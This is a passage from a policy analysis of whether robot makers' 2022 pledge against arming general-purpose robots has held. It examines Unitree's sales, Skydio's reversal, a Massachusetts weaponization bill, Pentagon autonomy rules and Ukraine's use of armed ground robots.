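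Unitree also promised not to support others in adding weapons. Evidence that it sold a robot to a buyer it knew would add a gun, or provided repairs or software for a robot that already had one, might prove a breach. Kharon could not establish how the PLA acquired its robots. Younten writes that Unitree confirmed supplying PLA units through universities, but Kharon, which traced the university sales, reports no such admission and got no reply to its questions. If a contract between Unitree and Jianshe came to light and covered the wolf, it would be much better evidence.

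Unitree's record looks worst on its promise to review customers' intended applications when possible. Nearly 30 Chinese universities have bought its products, and Kharon found that at least eight of its university customers hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. A licence alone proves little, because large universities do many kinds of work. Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, said it bought $1.15 million of Unitree products for research and teaching.

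The purchase by North University of China is harder to explain. The university is known for weapons research, and in documents from December 2022 it gave the purpose as "weapon science and technology". A reseller may have handled the sale, and the work may never have involved mounting a weapon. But even if Unitree had no duty to refuse the sale, a careful review should at least have identified a customer that named weapons as its field. The sale is also hard to reconcile with Unitree's claim to have no military-affiliated business.

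The Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, raises the same question outside China. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists it among the Unitree robots that American firms resell. The press covered it in June 2023, and the seller still had a page for it in March 2025, so Unitree can hardly claim it had no way of finding out about it. Unitree could argue that a flamethrower is a tool, since the signatories never defined a weapon.

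Unitree's best excuse is that it can't control what happens to its robots after a sale. A $1,600 robot sold on Amazon can reach almost anyone. Beijing also tightened restrictions in March 2025 on what people can publish about the military, and Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Kharon that Unitree could not disclose details of the PLA's use "without breaking the law". Neither its silence nor its denials are therefore strong evidence of whether it is guilty. But the new rules came ten months after the Cambodia footage, and they don't stop Unitree from checking its buyers.

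Sun is more sympathetic, arguing that Unitree "isn't really lying" because the Chinese system draws successful companies into military supply without needing their consent. Unitree's 364-page share prospectus never mentions the military. According to Kharon, emergency state funding rescued the company in 2017. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree received tax breaks worth about $10.6 million and earned 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue from research and education customers. This dependence gives it good reason not to ask state universities awkward questions, which helps explain why it might not vet its buyers but doesn't show that it was unable to vet them.

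Unitree may also have had more technical control over its robots than it has suggested. Boston Dynamics reserves the power to disable a Spot that a customer arms. In March 2025, security researchers reported an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's robots, switched on by default, and identified 1,900 connected machines, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The service gave Unitree a way to reach some robots even after they were resold, though an army could block it by keeping its robots offline, and there is no evidence that it could detect a gun.

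This evidence does not prove that Unitree broke its promise by arming robots or helping others to arm them. It is fair to say that Unitree could not enforce the promise in the case of the M-81, if a reseller did supply the robot, but not in the case of a sale to a university that stated its purpose. The public record best supports the charge that Unitree did not try to enforce the promise, although it may have turned buyers away without announcing it. Unitree could answer that charge without revealing anything about the PLA, for example by publishing the checks it requires of distributors or naming a distributor it dropped for supplying an armed robot.

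## Do company pledges affect which armed robots are built and used?

Pledges like the 2022 letter have had little visible effect on the armed robots that militaries build. They matter more to police forces and private buyers, who have fewer alternatives and more reason to honour a sales contract. A pledge could make a difference by denying a military the product, persuading other firms to follow, leading to a law, or changing what buyers and staff expect of a supplier.

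### Denying a military the product

If an American special operations unit wants 14 armed quadrupeds and Boston Dynamics refuses to let it arm Spot, the unit can buy Ghost's Vision 60 instead. A Spot costs roughly $100,000 and a Vision 60 about $160,000, so the refusal adds around $840,000 to the order. That is about an eighth of the $6.5 million contract for 14 CODiAQs, the armed version of the Vision 60, though the unit also gets a heavier robot.

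Boston Dynamics' refusal probably delays the unit only slightly. Special Operations Command was considering CODiAQ's weapons by May 2024, and its operators were due to receive their robots in October 2026. But an armed Spot would also have needed a weapon mount, aiming software and safety checks, so most of that wait would have happened anyway.

A force that Ghost won't supply has other options. Unitree's cheapest robot dog costs $1,600, and a reseller may not ask how it will be used, but a robot that small can carry only a light weapon. A state with its own arms industry can build a quadruped for combat, as China did with its robot wolves. The technology is only a small barrier because American researchers published the key designs. C4ISRNet's *China copies Pentagon-funded robot dog design in move to own the market* (2026) describes China's move to mass-produce robots based on them.

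A company's refusal to arm its robots would matter more if there were fewer suppliers. The Pentagon is no longer allowed to sign contracts directly with Unitree, which leaves Ghost as its main source of military quadrupeds. If Ghost also refused, the Pentagon would have to pay another company to develop one, which would take much longer than placing an order. The effect of Boston Dynamics' pledge on the American military therefore depends largely on Ghost, which has rejected the idea of refusing.

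A supplier can also keep some control after the sale. Boston Dynamics can disable the software of a Spot that a customer arms. An army can avoid this by buying another maker's robot, but a police department that paid $250,000 for its only Spot has more to lose, as do the hobbyists whose videos prompted the letter.

### Persuading other firms

No company appears to have joined the 2022 letter since its publication, and none appears to have formally left it. The lack of new signatories is weak evidence that the pledge has failed, since a firm can ban weapons in its own contracts without signing the letter. But the best-documented policy change at another American robot maker has been toward allowing weapons.

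Skydio, the largest American drone maker, sells to police forces, utilities and militaries. It never signed the letter, but in July 2020 it had published a similar promise: "We will not put weapons on our drones". It also said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2025 American soldiers in Germany dropped live grenades from a Skydio X10D, using a 3D-printed release mechanism, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). The company let the Army's experiments continue, although some people at Skydio wanted to stop them.

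In June 2026 Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to think it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He did not withdraw Skydio's opposition to fully autonomous weapons. Skydio's 2020 promise, which was still on its website, was only that it would not add weapons itself. Soldiers added the grenades in the grenade tests, so DroneXL goes too far in arguing that the tests were exactly what Skydio had promised not to do. The signatories of the 2022 letter also promised not to support others in adding weapons.

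In The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*, Bry gave two main reasons for the change. One, which resembles Ghost's, is that soldiers risk their lives and answer to elected leaders, so they should decide how to use their tools. He said it was "not our place" to give soldiers orders about this.

His other argument is about adverse selection, in which a rule drives away customers who would behave well and leaves those who won't. The US military has lawyers who read the terms of service, so if the terms forbid weapons, it will probably obey them or buy something else. Terrorists and hostile states will ignore the terms and buy or hack the drone anyway. A company's limits may therefore restrict only the side it would rather see win.

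The interviewer, Nilay Patel, replied that a company decides what to build as well as which uses to allow. It can refuse an order for a grenade dropper. A buyer who ignores the company's terms would then have to make a working weapon attachment without its help. The Army's 3D-printed dropper suggests that this is fairly easy for a simple weapon, but it would be harder for a gun that has to aim from a moving robot.

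Bry's argument also leaves out most customers, who are neither the US military nor its enemies. Police departments, companies and private owners have no democratic mandate to arm a robot, and they usually obey contracts, so terms of sale can restrain them. Skydio still says it will not sell to repressive regimes, which is the kind of political line Bry thinks companies draw badly.

DroneXL accepts that adverse selection is a problem but points out that Bry's reasoning would also let Skydio build whatever the military wants. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Guariglia (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that if a chief executive can drop a limit in an interview, the public needs a law. EFF argues that companies' ethical commitments currently do more than legislation to determine whether American police arm drones.

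### Turning a pledge into law

The signatories asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, and Boston Dynamics has supported a bill to do this in Massachusetts, its home state. One of its lawyers testified for the bill, according to The Robot Report. MassRobotics' *Robotics companies showcase innovation at the Massachusetts Statehouse* (2026) describes a July 2026 event at the State House where the company demonstrated its technology and the bill's sponsors again called for it to pass. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union also supports the bill.

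State legislators began this effort before the 2022 letter, filing similar bills in every session since 2017, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). The pledge may have helped by putting a well-known local manufacturer behind the idea. A version of the current bill reached the House in September 2023, eleven months after the letter, and a committee incorporated it into a new draft the following July. That draft had not advanced by the end of 2024, according to BillTrack50 (2024). The House passed the latest version by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026.

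The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon on it. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in prison. People could also sue over harm caused by a violation.

Unlike the 2022 letter, the bill defines a weapon. The definition covers devices meant to kill, injure or incapacitate people, or to threaten them with such harm. Its examples include chemical irritants and explosive devices. A flash-bang is meant to incapacitate people, so the bill would probably have prohibited the sale that Boston Dynamics cancelled in 2026, without relying on an ethics committee or staff protests to stop it.

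The exemptions allow most military work. They cover the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard, and defence companies working under a Pentagon contract or a waiver from the state attorney general. A Massachusetts company could still build an armed quadruped for the Army. The attorney general could also grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing weaponization.

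Police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They might blow open a door to reach a hostage, for example. The exemption does not cover using the robot's weapon against a person.

The bill became narrower in the House. As filed in January 2025, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025) required police to get a warrant before sending any robot onto private property where an officer would need one. The House version applies this rule only to robots with a weapon or "disrupter technology", such as equipment for disabling bombs. The rule would not cover an unarmed Spot with a camera, although Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the floor, described it as covering drones and robots generally. The House also removed flamethrowers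 from the examples of weapons, but the list is not exhaustive, so a court could still include them.

In June 2026 the bill was with the Senate's budget committee, according to Mintz (2026), a law firm. On 22 July, nine days before the scheduled end of formal sessions, the sponsors were still asking for a vote. The bill does not appear to have become law since. If it lapses with the current legislature in January 2027, the sponsors will have to file it again.

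The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised substantially in January 2023. The directive requires realistic testing and training, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

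The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Some human-supervised defensive systems don't need the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in an urgent case. A robot dog whose operator fires the gun doesn't need the review either, because the operator chooses the target. The directive therefore does little to replace the 2022 letter, whose signatories object to arming robots even when a person fires the gun. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without Congress, because it is department policy.

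UN talks also concentrate on autonomy. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the group's work was due to go to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result, and Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty.

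No new treaty on these weapons was in force in early December, whatever delegates agreed in November, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after twenty states accept it. Even a strict protocol would probably still allow remotely operated guns on robot dogs.

### What buyers and staff expect

Employees can hold their company to a public promise, as Boston Dynamics' staff did when they objected to the flash-bang sale. At Skydio, a 2020 promise did not stop the Army's grenade tests, even though some employees wanted the company to intervene. Bry says almost everyone who was once concerned about Skydio's police work now supports it, but he has an interest in saying so while recruiting, and people who still objected may have left.

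Outside advisers can have a similar effect. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, announced plans for a drone armed with one. Within a week, nine of its ethics board's 12 members resigned, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon paused the project after a public backlash, but later bought a company that makes military drones. Another firm, Campus Guardian Angel, has since planned trials of its drones in schools in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026. EFF says the drones can crash into an attacker and shoot irritants. The resignations helped delay Axon's product but did not stop other companies from pursuing the idea.

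A supplier that limits how a government can use its products may lose more than one order. The clearest example is a software company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company's products out of defence work.

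The courts have disagreed about the response. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

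The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning could worry a robot maker, because Boston Dynamics' power to disable an armed Spot also lets it switch off a government customer's equipment. The Pentagon has not publicly made this complaint about Boston Dynamics, and it has less reason to object to the restrictions on Spot when it can buy a Vision 60. Even so, a company considering a similar clause now has to consider that a military might treat the clause as a threat.

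### Which ground robots armies are buying

Legged robots are a small part of military robotics. Ukraine planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, according to eWeek's *Ukraine Plans 25,000 Ground Robots as Battlefield Automation Accelerates* (2026). Ghost's total for quadrupeds is a little over 1,000 in more than a decade. Ground robots are also far less common than aerial drones. Jacoby's *The Next Big Thing in the Ukraine War* (2026) gives Ukraine's goal as 50,000 ground robots a year, compared with more than 7 million aerial drones in 2026.

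The Ukrainian totals do not separate legged robots from the rest, but the machines in regular use are overwhelmingly wheeled or tracked. They mostly carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and do engineering work. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes some that carry guns and others that drive explosives into Russian positions and blow up. Wheeled and tracked vehicles suit these jobs because they can carry heavy loads and are cheap enough to lose. The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, according to War on the Rocks.

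These robots have also taken part in assaults. CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth* describes an operation near Kupiansk in which ground robots and strike drones cleared a Russian strongpoint without any Ukrainian soldiers entering the battlefield. This is much stronger evidence that armed ground robots are useful in combat than any robot dog trial so far.

The letter has little effect on armed ground vehicles, because it does not cover vehicles designed as weapons, even ones that attack without human approval. It could cover a wheeled robot that began as a civilian product, but an army that wants an armed ground vehicle can order one from a defence company that has made no pledge.

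The Pentagon is starting to follow Ukraine in using ground robots more widely, though many of its vehicles are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). In autumn 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare (C4ISRNet). That August, the Army had chosen six companies to develop robots that resupply infantry and evacuate casualties. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) does not specify how the robots will move, but neither Ghost nor any signatory of the 2022 letter is on the list. An Army unit will test the robots in early 2027, before the service decides whether to order production.

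American forces are trying armed vehicles as well. In the 2026 African Lion exercise, soldiers and Marines used two ground vehicles from Overland AI, one of those six companies, in missions that included covering fire and clearing wire, according to Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026). The Marine Corps' uncrewed coastal defence vehicle is heading for full production, according to Shephard's *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality*. The known American order for armed quadrupeds is the 14 CODiAQs. For each of those, Ukraine planned to contract nearly 1,800 ground robots in six months.
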